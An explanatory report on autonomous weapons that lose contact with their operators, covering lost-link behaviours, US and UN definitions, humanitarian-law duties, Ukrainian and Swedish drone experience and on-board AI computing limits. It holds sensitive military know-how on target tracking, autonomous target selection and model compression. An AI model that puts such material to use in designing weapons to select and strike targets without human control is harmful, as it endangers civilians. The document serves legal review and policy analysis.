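# Autonomous weapons that lose contact: on-board AI, pre-programmed rules of engagement and how to judge them

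## What a weapon has to go on when it loses contact

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have fielded such weapons for decades, mostly at sea and in air defence, and manufacturers now fit them with artificial intelligence that runs on the weapon itself. Many also carry a radio link that lets an operator watch, correct or call off the weapon. If the link fails, the operator can do none of this, and the weapon can act only on what it carried at launch. So the lawyer who reviews the weapon, the engineer who tests it and the commander who authorises its use must do most of their judging in advance.

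### Why links fail

Communications denial is the loss of the link between a weapon and its operator through jamming, distance, terrain or damage. A radio receiver has to pick the operator's signal out of background noise, and in open air, doubling the distance cuts the signal's power to a quarter. Hills and the curve of the earth block many frequencies, and sea water blocks nearly all of them. An enemy can also destroy the ground station or the aircraft that relays the signal.

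Jamming adds noise until the receiver can no longer find the signal, and the jammer is often closer to the weapon than the operator is. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that many such attacks target an area rather than a single platform. An enemy can therefore cut a weapon's link without having noticed the weapon.

The US military has treated degraded communications as a possible cause of accidents since at least 2012. Its first directive on autonomy in weapons listed them with human error, coding errors and cyber attack as failures that could lead to unintended engagements, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time.

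### What remains on board

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how an autonomous weapon compares its sensor readings with target profiles and acts on the result. Target profiles are stored descriptions that people programmed beforehand. Newer weapons may make the comparison with a trained model, a program whose internal numbers engineers have set using many examples. The weapon may also hold maps, and it holds encoded constraints, which are rules that a machine can check, such as the edges of a search area or the time when permission to attack expires.

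Only the sensor readings are new. The model, the stored data and the rules date from launch or earlier, some from long before. How much this matters depends on how fast the surroundings change. Boulanin and colleagues describe a house that enemy troops have been using, which stops being a lawful target once they leave. An overhead camera may record the same walls and roof before and after they leave.

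### Old weapons with fixed criteria

Weapons that act alone on stored criteria are older than the microprocessor. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former US deputy defence secretary Robert Work for the Washington think tank CNAS, starts the American history in May 1943 with the Mk-24 "Fido" torpedo. Aircraft dropped it near German submarines, and it steered towards a submarine's noise using underwater microphones around its middle.

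The US Navy fielded the CAPTOR mine in 1979. Crews anchored it in deep water and left. Its sonar filtered out surface ships, and when it detected a hostile submarine, the mine released a torpedo with no further human involvement. Work judges the risk of a mistaken attack to be extremely low, as much because of the mine's location as its sonar. There were no civilian objects at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

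After the 1991 Gulf War the United States applied the same idea on land, developing LOCAAS, a small flying weapon for hunting mobile missile launchers. It could fly out 70 miles (about 110 km), search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and attack anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search grew wider or longer. A data link would have let the weapon request human input, but it would also have raised the cost and, as Work notes, created a new vulnerability.

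Israel's Harpy, which did enter service, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. The law professor Aurel Sari describes how it works in *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026). A crew can launch Harpy into a designated area without knowing where any target is. The weapon searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar stops emitting, the weapon breaks off its attack. Saxon observes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) that with such a weapon the last human decision is the decision to launch, and nobody makes a separate judgement about the target.

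### What learned models change

Engineers wrote the criteria for these older weapons themselves, such as a kind of sound or a radar's signature. With a learned model, engineers supply labelled examples, and a training process adjusts the model's numbers until its outputs fit the labels. The finished model typically scores how closely an object resembles the target class, and people decide how high the score must be. Nobody can read the criterion from the model's numbers the way an engineer can read a list of radar signatures.

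Sari's example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli firm Rafael. Its recognition mode learns the features of target types before a strike and matches the view from its camera against them. Those features are proxies, because the model responds to something like shape or heat, while the legal issue is whether a vehicle is a military objective. A camera can pick out a radar vehicle whose radar is switched off, which a weapon that homes on emissions cannot do. But the signal of a known air-defence radar is strong evidence of what is sending it, while a vehicle's outline is weaker evidence because many civilian lorries have roughly the outline of a military one. A learned model is also vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use, which snow may be enough to cause.

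Supporters of these models point to human error. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, with human operators making most of the mistakes. He expects AI to reduce that number. The figure shows how much room there is for improvement, but it is not evidence that a particular model would do better, especially when nobody is in contact to check it.

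Models also differ in whether they keep learning after launch. Boulanin and colleagues report that critics call weapons that keep learning "unpredictable by design", and Lundgren and Wood think that a system able to alter its own program in use almost certainly could not go through the testing required before fielding. A model that stays fixed is at least the same one the testers examined. It can still have unexpected effects, because these depend on surroundings that nobody could observe beforehand. Boulanin and colleagues make the same point about weapons that run on simple if-then rules.

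### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and the trouble with loops

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. According to Work, a person picks a semi-autonomous weapon's target before activating it, while an autonomous weapon selects its own target after a person activates it.

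The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is harder to draw when the target is a group. One American bomb releases 40 small charges over a group of vehicles, and each charge finds its own vehicle. In US terms the bomb is semi-autonomous, because a person chose the group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* doubts that the American categories are fine enough to handle different kinds of target group. The categories may also change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, so a reviewer should check which version applies.

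A United Nations expert group adopted a description of lethal autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair reported during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In a United Nations transcript of the group's session, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to engage, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The description is a working one and is not binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the review conference in November ended without a mandate for a treaty, which the United States and Russia opposed.

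Many people instead sort weapons by whether a human is in, on or out of the "loop". A weapon with a human in the loop waits for approval, and one with a human on the loop acts by itself while someone supervises and can override it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a definition of weapons with the human out of the loop as those that select targets and deliver force "without any human input or interaction".

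These labels are a poor fit for a weapon with an unreliable link. When a supervised munition's radio fails, the human goes from "on the loop" to "out of the loop" although nothing in the munition has changed, so the label describes the state of the radio. The label also doesn't determine what a weapon built to wait for approval will do when no approval can arrive. The phrase "without any human input" is wrong for every weapon described so far, since people chose what each would attack and where it would search. Manufacturers can also use these terms loosely. In 2015, Harpy's manufacturer told Saxon in correspondence that there was always a "man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquired targets, while its promotional material described Harpy as detecting and destroying radars autonomously.

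In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) quotes an Air Force ethicist as saying that the answer "depends upon where we draw the loop". Deveraux concludes that humans always control these weapons, because humans design them, task them and decide when and where to use them. This describes responsibility fairly but overstates control, because someone who set the search area at launch cannot respond to what enters it half an hour later.

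The US and UN definitions avoid the difficulty because they are based on what a weapon can do. Under them, a weapon that can select and engage targets alone is autonomous from activation, even while an operator is watching.

### Orders, law and the review of new weapons

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when, where, against whom and how a force may use weapons. They may be stricter than the law but not more permissive. Deptula's *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* quotes a passage of the US directive that requires users to comply with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and ROE, and lists each separately. An attack can comply with one and break another. For example, destroying a radar vehicle near a neutral border might be lawful but break ROE that forbid any strike within five kilometres of that border for diplomatic reasons.

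International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Three of its duties come up often with autonomous weapons.

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives, and never at other civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances of the moment.
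- Proportionality: even against a lawful target, nobody may launch an attack that they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive.

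Proportionality has no fixed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. Boulanin and colleagues stress that it requires a value judgement about a particular situation, while a weapon works on technical indicators. They also stress that many experts think statistical tools can inform that judgement but not replace it. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific object under attack, so establishing that a type of launcher is a lawful target doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is one. With Harpy, people decided before launch which type of target was lawful and left the machine to determine whether a specific object qualified. Lawyers disagree about what the law requires of that arrangement.

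The experts convened by Boulanin and colleagues also disagreed about whether better technology could ever overcome such problems, but they agreed on a minimum of three kinds of human control: over the weapon's parameters of use, over the environment in which people use it, and through interaction with the machine during use. Losing the link removes the third, so human control then depends entirely on the other two.

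A government's lawyers review a weapon before it reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges member states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A weapon fails if users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. Each state runs its own reviews, and no international body checks them. The United States never joined the protocol, but its policy still requires a legal review of every weapon and its intended use, as CNAS notes. Passing review does not make every attack with the weapon lawful, so a commander must still apply the three duties to each launch. If the weapon may lose its link, the review must also cover its intended use after the loss.

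### A fictional case: sixty minutes, five of them with a link

In an invented example, a commander launches a loitering munition into a square 10 km on a side, with permission to attack for 60 minutes. Reviewers have approved the weapon for use against one class of air-defence radar vehicle. Its recognition model does not change after launch. An operator supervises it over a radio link, which fails at minute 5.

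The munition is autonomous under the US definition because it selects individual vehicles that no operator has picked out. It also fits the UN group's description because the commander specified a class of target rather than a particular formation, and a strike on a crewed vehicle can kill. Its search square covers 100 square kilometres, somewhat less than the LOCAAS search area that worried the Pentagon. Nobody can update it for 55 of its 60 minutes, even if a radar vehicle parks beside a clinic or a ceasefire begins.

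A reviewer has to answer these questions about it:

1. What will the munition do at minute 5, and who decided that?
2. Can its on-board computer run the recognition model well enough, and what does it lose without a distant data centre?
3. Can someone write the rules of engagement as conditions that a machine can check?
4. What on board stops an action that breaks a rule, and how much can engineers prove about it?
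5. How often would the munition choose the wrong object, and how much testing would it take to find out?
6. What happens if the enemy who cut the link also deceives the sensors?
7. Which legal judgements can people make before launch, and for how long do those judgements hold?
8. Who authorises the launch, what record do they keep, and who answers for the result?
9. For which missions, if any, can rules written in advance stand in for a human in contact?

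## Establish what the weapon will do when the link fails

The munition in the fictional case loses contact with its operator at minute 5. It then follows its lost-link behaviour, which is what engineers have programmed it to do without contact. Some weapons have only one such behaviour, while in others the crew picks one before launch. A reviewer needs to know which kind is under review, because a crew can change the setting long after the review.

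### When a link counts as lost

Radio links often drop out for a moment and come back, so designers have to set a timeout, the length of silence after which the weapon treats the link as lost. If the timeout is very short, harmless dropouts keep triggering the lost-link behaviour. If it is long, the weapon continues under its normal rules with nobody supervising it, and it may attack before the timeout expires. A munition flying at 100 km/h covers about 280 metres during a ten-second timeout.

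A drone can lose its link without enemy interference. Ukrainian units fly a strike drone called Hornet, which communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. According to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Business Insider, the signal can disappear when the drone manoeuvres sharply or dives steeply. A drone that dives onto its target may therefore lose contact in the last seconds of an ordinary attack.

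A link can also fail in only one direction. The operator may still be able to call off the attack but have no video to judge whether to, or may see a mistake happening on video but be unable to send the command to stop it. Drones that fly as a group also have links to each other, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists the behaviour of a drone that loses its swarm or its swarm leader among the concerns that swarms add. Satellite navigation is separate from the radio link, and a jammer may block both or only the radio link. The reviewer should ask what the weapon will do in each of these cases.

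### Five behaviours, from most to least restrictive

The most restrictive thing a weapon can do when the link fails is disarm. It makes its warhead safe or destroys itself, and the mission ends. The people who chose this behaviour decided that no attack was worth making without contact, so no judgement about a target has to remain valid after the link fails. An early example in international law is the 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines, which forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. The disarming mechanism may fail and leave a live warhead on the ground, and even a safe munition can be dangerous when it falls from the sky. Disarming also has a military disadvantage. An enemy with a jammer can stop every weapon that behaves this way, which gives commanders a reason to switch the behaviour off.

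A weapon may instead return to its crew or fly to another recovery point. People choose the route and landing place in advance, assuming that both will still be safe when the weapon gets there. Many loitering munitions cannot land, so returning only changes where they disarm. The weapon also needs an accurate position. If it navigates by satellite and the enemy is jamming that signal as well, it may drift off its route with a live warhead. Friendly air defences may fail to recognise it on the way back, and an enemy who follows it will find the crew.

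A weapon that waits for contact circles or hovers, without attacking, until the link to the operator returns. Someone has to decide where it waits, for how long, and what it does when the time or fuel runs out, so a manufacturer who says only that the weapon waits has given an incomplete answer. Regaining contact is also risky, because the operator sees a scene that nobody has watched for perhaps twenty minutes and may have only a minute of fuel left in which to approve or refuse an attack.

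A less restrictive weapon continues to a target that a human has already selected. This assumes that nothing important changes before impact, which is usually a small assumption if the weapon strikes three seconds after losing the link and a large one if it strikes twenty minutes later. An ambulance may stop beside the target, or the target's crew may surrender, and nobody can call the weapon off. The weapon may also start following a different object from the one the operator chose. If the selected target is a set of coordinates, the weapon will strike whatever is there when it arrives.

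The least restrictive option is a weapon that chooses a target within a class, as Harpy does with or without a link. People decide on the class, the area and the period, but not the specific object. Everything that can go wrong with a selected target can also go wrong here, and the weapon may accept an object that doesn't belong to the class. Even if it identifies the class correctly, it may be wrong to attack, for instance if the radar vehicle is a wreck beside a clinic.

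This ranking measures how freely the weapon may use force, which is not quite the same as how dangerous it is. A drone two seconds from a tank in an empty field may endanger fewer people by continuing its attack than by turning back over a town. Designers can address this by making the behaviour depend on the phase of flight, or by combining several behaviours, so that a weapon waits for two minutes, then heads home, and disarms if it strays outside a boundary.

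Such chains are easy to get wrong, and a reviewer can ask to see the whole chain. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive calls the document that shows it a "state transition matrix", which sets out how a system can move from one operating state to another. A lost-link mode is one such state, so the matrix should show what puts the weapon into that mode and what takes it out, including whether the operator regains control when the link returns.

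### Last-mile guidance and selection by the machine

Manufacturers describe much lost-link technology as "last mile" autonomy. Wood and colleagues find that the phrase covers two different things. In some weapons, the machine makes the final selection itself, within narrow parameters that people have set. In others, autonomy takes over only if the link fails, so that the mission can still succeed. They call the second kind a fail-safe. The term can mislead because here it means that the attack goes ahead, while in most engineering a fail-safe leaves a broken machine in a harmless state, as when a train's brakes close because the air pressure has dropped.

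The American definitions offer a workable test. The Department of Defense defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement. The test is whether, before the link failed, a person had picked out the object that the weapon later hit. If so, the software only guided the weapon, which remains semi-autonomous. If the person had chosen only a model of tank and the software found one, the software selected the target under both the directive and the UN group's description.

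Product descriptions seldom make clear what a weapon will do when the link fails. Wood and colleagues quote the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones as saying that its module "enables precise targeting even if communication is lost". They also quote a description of Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, which says its algorithm can automatically capture fixed targets in an emergency "without operator intervention". A reviewer can't tell from either phrase whether a person chose the target beforehand.

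The test also gets harder to apply once the target moves. A typical tracker starts from a patch of the video image the operator has marked. In each new frame, it searches nearby for the area that best matches the patch, and it usually updates its stored image as the vehicle turns or grows larger in view. If smoke, trees or a bridge hide the vehicle, the tracker has nothing to match. It can then stop tracking or search a wider area for something similar.

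Suppose the marked vehicle is a lorry that can drive at 30 km/h in any direction. Ten seconds after it disappears, it may be anywhere within 83 metres, a circle of about 2 hectares. After a minute the radius is 500 metres and the circle is about 79 hectares, because the area grows with the square of the time. If there is one similar lorry for every 10 hectares, the smaller circle will hold on average 0.2 of them and the larger one about 8. A tracker that finds a match after ten seconds has probably found the same lorry. After a minute, a match based on appearance alone is weak evidence that the lorry is the same one, and if the weapon attacks, it has in effect selected a target from a class.

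Nothing in the software marks the point where guidance becomes target selection, but a reviewer can ask how long the tracker may search, how far from the last sighting, what it uses besides resemblance to confirm that it has found the same object, and what it does when the match is uncertain. A tracker that breaks off the attack after a second or two without a match stays close to pure guidance, while one that keeps looking until it finds something is selecting targets.

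American policy tolerates some of this blurring by classing certain "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, which use their own sensors to find the target after launch, as semi-autonomous. The crew is supposed to time and aim the launch so that the sensor, when it switches on, is likely to detect only targets an operator selected. If the target has driven off in the meantime and a bus has taken its place, the weapon could hit the bus even though it is classed as semi-autonomous.

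Wood and colleagues expect the problems of last-mile systems to be mostly ones of reliability, predictability and mistaken targeting. Their example is Cheongeom, whose developers trained its algorithm on more than 800,000 frames. That is a little over nine hours of film at 24 frames per second, or less than four at 60. The comparison is rough, since still images picked for variety contain far more information than consecutive frames of film, as they partly concede, but it is a fair reason not to be impressed by the number. Their list of problems seems right as long as the tracker stays on the object that someone marked. If the tracker switches to another object, a further problem is that nobody chose what the weapon hit.

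### What forces have fielded and tested

Ukraine has the most experience with weapons that finish an attack after losing contact. 24 Канал reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment and a former drone operator, told Business Insider that a large share of the country's current drones have a target-lock function. The operator finds and marks an object, and the drone then tracks it and corrects its own course until impact, even if jamming cuts off the video or the commands. The Ukrainian company F-Drones builds this function into its LITAVR drone, and another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells a module, TFL-1, that fits various types of drone.

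Zhluktenko stressed that these are not fully autonomous weapons, because the operator still decides what to attack. Valle (2026) likewise reports in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering weekly, that pilots fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the last stretch. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. On these accounts, most Ukrainian drones belong with the weapons that continue to a selected target, though the doubts about trackers still apply.

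Besides countering jamming, the technology lets one operator control more drones at once, a representative of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics told Business Insider. That weakens supervision even while the link works, because one person can't watch several video feeds closely. The Ukrainian defence ministry speaks of automating up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, with the operator only designating the target. That figure is the share of the work the machine does, not its success rate.

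Ukraine's Spider Web operation brought such functions to wide attention in June 2025. Lorries carried hidden drones near Russian air bases, and the drones then attacked aircraft on the ground. 24 Канал reported that drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route and struck their assigned targets automatically. President Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and a corresponding number of operators, which suggests that people flew most of them and that autonomy was the fallback. The setting was also an easy one for autonomy, because parked bombers are large, distinctive and stationary, and military airfields contain few civilian objects that look like them. Success there is poor evidence of how the same software would perform on a road with mixed traffic.

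Published hit rates are scarce. The most quoted figures come from Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS, who wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance in the final phase raised the share of successful Ukrainian drone attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. That reduces the number of drones needed per target from between five and ten to fewer than two. These broad ranges come from wartime practice, not a controlled trial, so nobody can tell how much of the gain is due to the software and how much to differences in jamming, pilots or targets. They also measure only how often a drone hit what its operator had marked, not how often it hit something else, which is the figure a legal reviewer would want first.

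A Swedish test went further than Ukrainian practice. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on 21 September that a Swedish drone had chosen a target and successfully bombed it, using a map that people had drawn. People thus decided where it could strike, much as a crew gives Harpy a search area, but the drone chose the object. A weapon that fell back on this software after losing its link would therefore be choosing within a class. One successful strike shows that the software can choose and hit a target, but not how often it would choose wrongly.

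The US military had tried something similar with groups of aircraft some years earlier, in a programme called Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In tests in Arizona that DARPA described in 2018, a mission commander at first supervised a group of drones, and then communications degraded or failed altogether. DARPA reported that the drones kept to the intent of the mission plan and pursued its objectives without live human direction, sharing information and dividing up the tasks among themselves. CODE doesn't fit neatly into any of the five behaviours. If the plan names each target, the drones are continuing to selected targets and only working out which drone goes where. They are selecting targets themselves if the plan names only a type of target or lets them respond to threats that appear on the way.

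### The lost-communications clause in American policy

The United States once had an explicit rule for lost links. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive required semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms, or integrated with them, to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", the system would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. Under this rule, a weapon that lost contact could disarm, return, wait or continue to a target the operator had already selected, but it could not choose its own target from within a class.

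The clause applied only to semi-autonomous weapons, so a weapon that officials had approved as autonomous could keep choosing targets after losing its link. It also required the weapon to be designed a certain way, so ordering the crew to avoid certain uses would not have satisfied it.

The Pentagon dropped the clause when it reissued the directive in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the new version, spoke of "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and said that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon. The deletion arguably changed little, because a weapon that starts picking its own targets when the link drops is by definition not semi-autonomous. The 2023 text also exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an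 autonomous weapon system". Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original directive, reads this in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as making clear that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. That includes a weapon that switches to its own target selection after losing contact. The directive now calls for senior officials to review a design that it used to ban for semi-autonomous weapons.

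The 2012 clause depended on what the weapon could do without its link, while the 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon uses the word "intended" and so depends on what its users mean it to do. Just Security points out that some weapons able to act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts their use. The operator applies that restriction and can't do so once the link is lost, but the weapon can still act autonomously. A reviewer who finds "semi-autonomous" in a weapon's file should therefore ask whether software or only an instruction prevents the weapon from selecting targets on its own.

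The 2023 text still requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator, and without a link it can only end the engagement. Scharre notes that the limit on area is new, and concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on time and geography. But a weapon that loses contact may continue while it is within those limits.

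The directive's glossary defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one that lets operators step in and end engagements before the damage becomes unacceptable, "including in the event of a weapon system failure". Its definition of failure includes degraded communications and jamming. Taken literally, these definitions mean that a weapon that keeps attacking after its only link has failed was never operator-supervised, even if somebody was watching it until then. This matters because the directive exempts certain supervised defensive weapons from the senior review. The 2012 text required those weapons to be at an installation or on a platform with people, who could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand, as Scharre explains. The 2023 text lets them be elsewhere on a network or protect uncrewed vehicles. There may then be nobody close enough to shut the weapon down by hand, in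 which case supervision depends entirely on the link.

Neither version requires designers to choose the most cautious behaviour. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's aims, and specifies that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

The 2023 wording may not last. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update by 3 September, which was still pending when Just Security wrote about it in late July. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego was worried about the "compressed" timetable. In his letter, Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against manipulation by adversaries intended to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. Deliberately cutting a link would be one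 such method. Anyone relying on the 2023 wording should first confirm that it is still in force and, if it has been replaced, check the new version for a clause on lost communications.

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life cycle. It accepts that people can be involved by supervising a weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters in advance. A weapon that loses its link loses the supervision but keeps the parameters, so whether it still meets the policy depends on whether those parameters were enough for the context. Designers could test a weapon against the old American clause by cutting the link and checking whether it attacked anything that nobody had selected. The British standard covers more weapons, including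 fully autonomous ones, but it requires a judgement on which two reviewers could disagree.

### The fictional munition under each behaviour

The munition in the fictional case is autonomous whichever lost-link behaviour it has, so the 2012 clause would never have applied to it. The behaviour determines whether the munition may go on attacking alone for 55 minutes or not at all.

If the munition instead required an operator to pick every target while the link worked, its lost-link behaviour would also decide its classification. The last column of the table gives the American category of this variant.

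| Lost-link behaviour | What the munition does after minute 5 | Who picks what it attacks while out of contact | Category of the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm | Makes its warhead safe and comes down | Nobody, as it attacks nothing | Semi-autonomous |
| Return | Flies to a recovery point, if it can land | Nobody, as it attacks nothing | Semi-autonomous |
| Wait for contact | Circles until the link returns or its permission expires at minute 60 | Nobody, as it attacks nothing | Semi-autonomous |
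| Continue to a selected target | Attacks a vehicle that the operator marked before minute 5; with none marked, it needs another behaviour | The operator | Semi-autonomous, as long as the tracker stays on that vehicle |
| Choose within the class | Searches the square and attacks a vehicle that matches its target profile | The machine, within the class, area and period that people set | Autonomous |

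The variants in the first four rows are weapons that a person aims, while the one in the last row is an autonomous weapon that requests permission when it has a link. The two kinds look the same to an observer while their links work, so a tester has to cut the link to tell them apart.

If the commander's munition has the last behaviour, its recognition model may have to work without help for 55 minutes on a computer small enough to fit inside the airframe.

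## Check what the on-board computer can run and what is lost without the cloud

Edge computing means running a model on the device itself instead of in a distant data centre, or "cloud". Edge computers are small, so a reviewer needs to know what kind of model will fit, how much detail it can use and how long it takes to answer.

### Detectors and language models

Most on-board models that armed forces have fielded are object detectors and trackers. A detector takes one picture and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "lorry" and a score between 0 and 1. A tracker follows one box, or a patch that an operator has marked, from frame to frame. Neither program processes words, so neither can use a message about a ceasefire or answer a question about proportionality.

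A language model takes in text, and often pictures, and writes text a fragment at a time. Armed forces have used such models mostly for staff work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, simulation and operational planning among the US military's uses of Claude, a language model from Amodei's company, Anthropic.

Detectors and language models fail in different ways, so test results for one are poor evidence about the other. A detector may give a bus a high score as a missile launcher, while a language model may misread an order or recommend an unlawful attack in fluent prose. Defense One (2026) quotes researchers who point out that a drone following waypoints "cannot misinterpret an instruction", while a system built around an AI agent can.

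A few companies are trying to put relatives of language models on board. The American start-up Scout AI uses vision-language-action models, which turn video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction into commands for the robot (Flaherty, *Swarm control*). New Atlas contrasts them with the hand-written if-then plans that most autonomous systems have followed until now. In a demonstration described by TechSpot, a person typed in an order and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission. It passed tasks to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and on drones, and one drone blew up an unarmed test lorry without further human involvement. One success against a lone lorry doesn't show how often these models would pick the wrong vehicle.

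### What fits inside the airframe

Engineers measure a model's size by counting its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The memory the parameters need, in bytes, is their count multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

| Model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 20 million parameters | 40 MB | 20 MB | 10 MB |
| Language model, 3 billion | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
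| Language model, 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |
| Language model, 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 50 GB |

These figures leave out working memory, which grows with the size of the picture or the length of the text.

According to IDGA, an organiser of defence conferences, Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules are in effect the reference platform for on-board AI, with speeds from tens to hundreds of trillions of operations per second. They draw roughly 7 to 60 watts and have 4 to 64 gigabytes of memory. Any of them can hold an object detector. The bigger ones can hold a language model with 10 billion parameters, but one with 100 billion would nearly fill the largest module even at 4 bits per parameter. Chip makers usually quote speeds for calculations with numbers of 8 bits or fewer, so an advertised speed assumes that engineers have compressed the model.

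The computer also takes a share of the weapon's limited energy and weight. If a small electric munition has a 300 watt-hour battery, a 30-watt computer uses a tenth of it in an hour, and a bigger battery makes the aircraft heavier. Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A sealed airframe may have no fan, and chips are designed to slow down when they get too hot. A detector that handles 30 pictures a second on a test bench may manage fewer after 50 minutes of flight in summer.

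The computer's cost matters more in a munition than in a reusable aircraft, because a munition destroys its computer when it hits its target. This pushes manufacturers towards the cheapest adequate chip. If they switch to a cheaper one after the legal review, they may have to shrink the model again, and the reviewer's test results would then be for a model the weapon no longer uses.

A small computer also limits how much detail the detector can use. Suppose a camera's picture is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high and covers ground 200 metres across. A six-metre lorry in it is about 58 pixels long. Many detectors work on smaller pictures, and if the software shrinks this one to 640 pixels across, the lorry is 19 pixels long and a one-metre-wide red cross on its roof goes from about ten pixels across to three. The software can instead cut the full picture into six tiles and run the detector on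 each, which keeps the detail but takes six times as long.

That delay is usually tolerable for a detector. If one run takes 30 milliseconds, six take 180, and a munition flying at 100 km/h covers five metres in that time. Language models are far slower because the computer generally has to read all the parameters from memory for every fragment of text it writes. A 3-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 6 gigabytes, so a computer whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes a second can write no more than about 17 fragments a second. At that rate, an answer of 300 fragments takes about 18 seconds, during which the munition flies 500 metres.

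These programs usually share the computer with other software. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), a software vendor's account of a drone flying in the Swedish Arctic with no network, stresses that such a flight requires perception, spatial reasoning and decision software to work together. A reviewer should therefore ask for timings measured on the production computer with all its software running, over the weapon's maximum flight time and at the hottest and coldest temperatures it may meet.

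### How engineers shrink a model

Quantization means storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and power. In a simple 4-bit scheme, each stored value is a whole number from −7 to 7. For example, four of the model's original parameters might be 0.70, −0.62, 0.31 and 0.04.

1. The software finds the largest of them, ignoring minus signs: 0.70.
2. It divides this by 7 to get a step size of 0.10.
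3. It divides each parameter by the step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, giving 7, −6, 3 and 0.
4. It stores those whole numbers and a single copy of the step size.
5. When the model runs, the computer multiplies them by the step size and gets 0.70, −0.60, 0.30 and 0.

The largest number is unchanged, two have shifted slightly and the smallest has become zero. One unusually large number would cause much larger errors. If the group also contained 7.0, the step size would be 1, and the original four would be rounded to 1, −1, 0 and 0. Engineers limit this problem by giving each small group of parameters its own step size. An 8-bit scheme has 127 levels on each side of zero, so with a maximum of 0.70 no number shifts by more than about 0.003.

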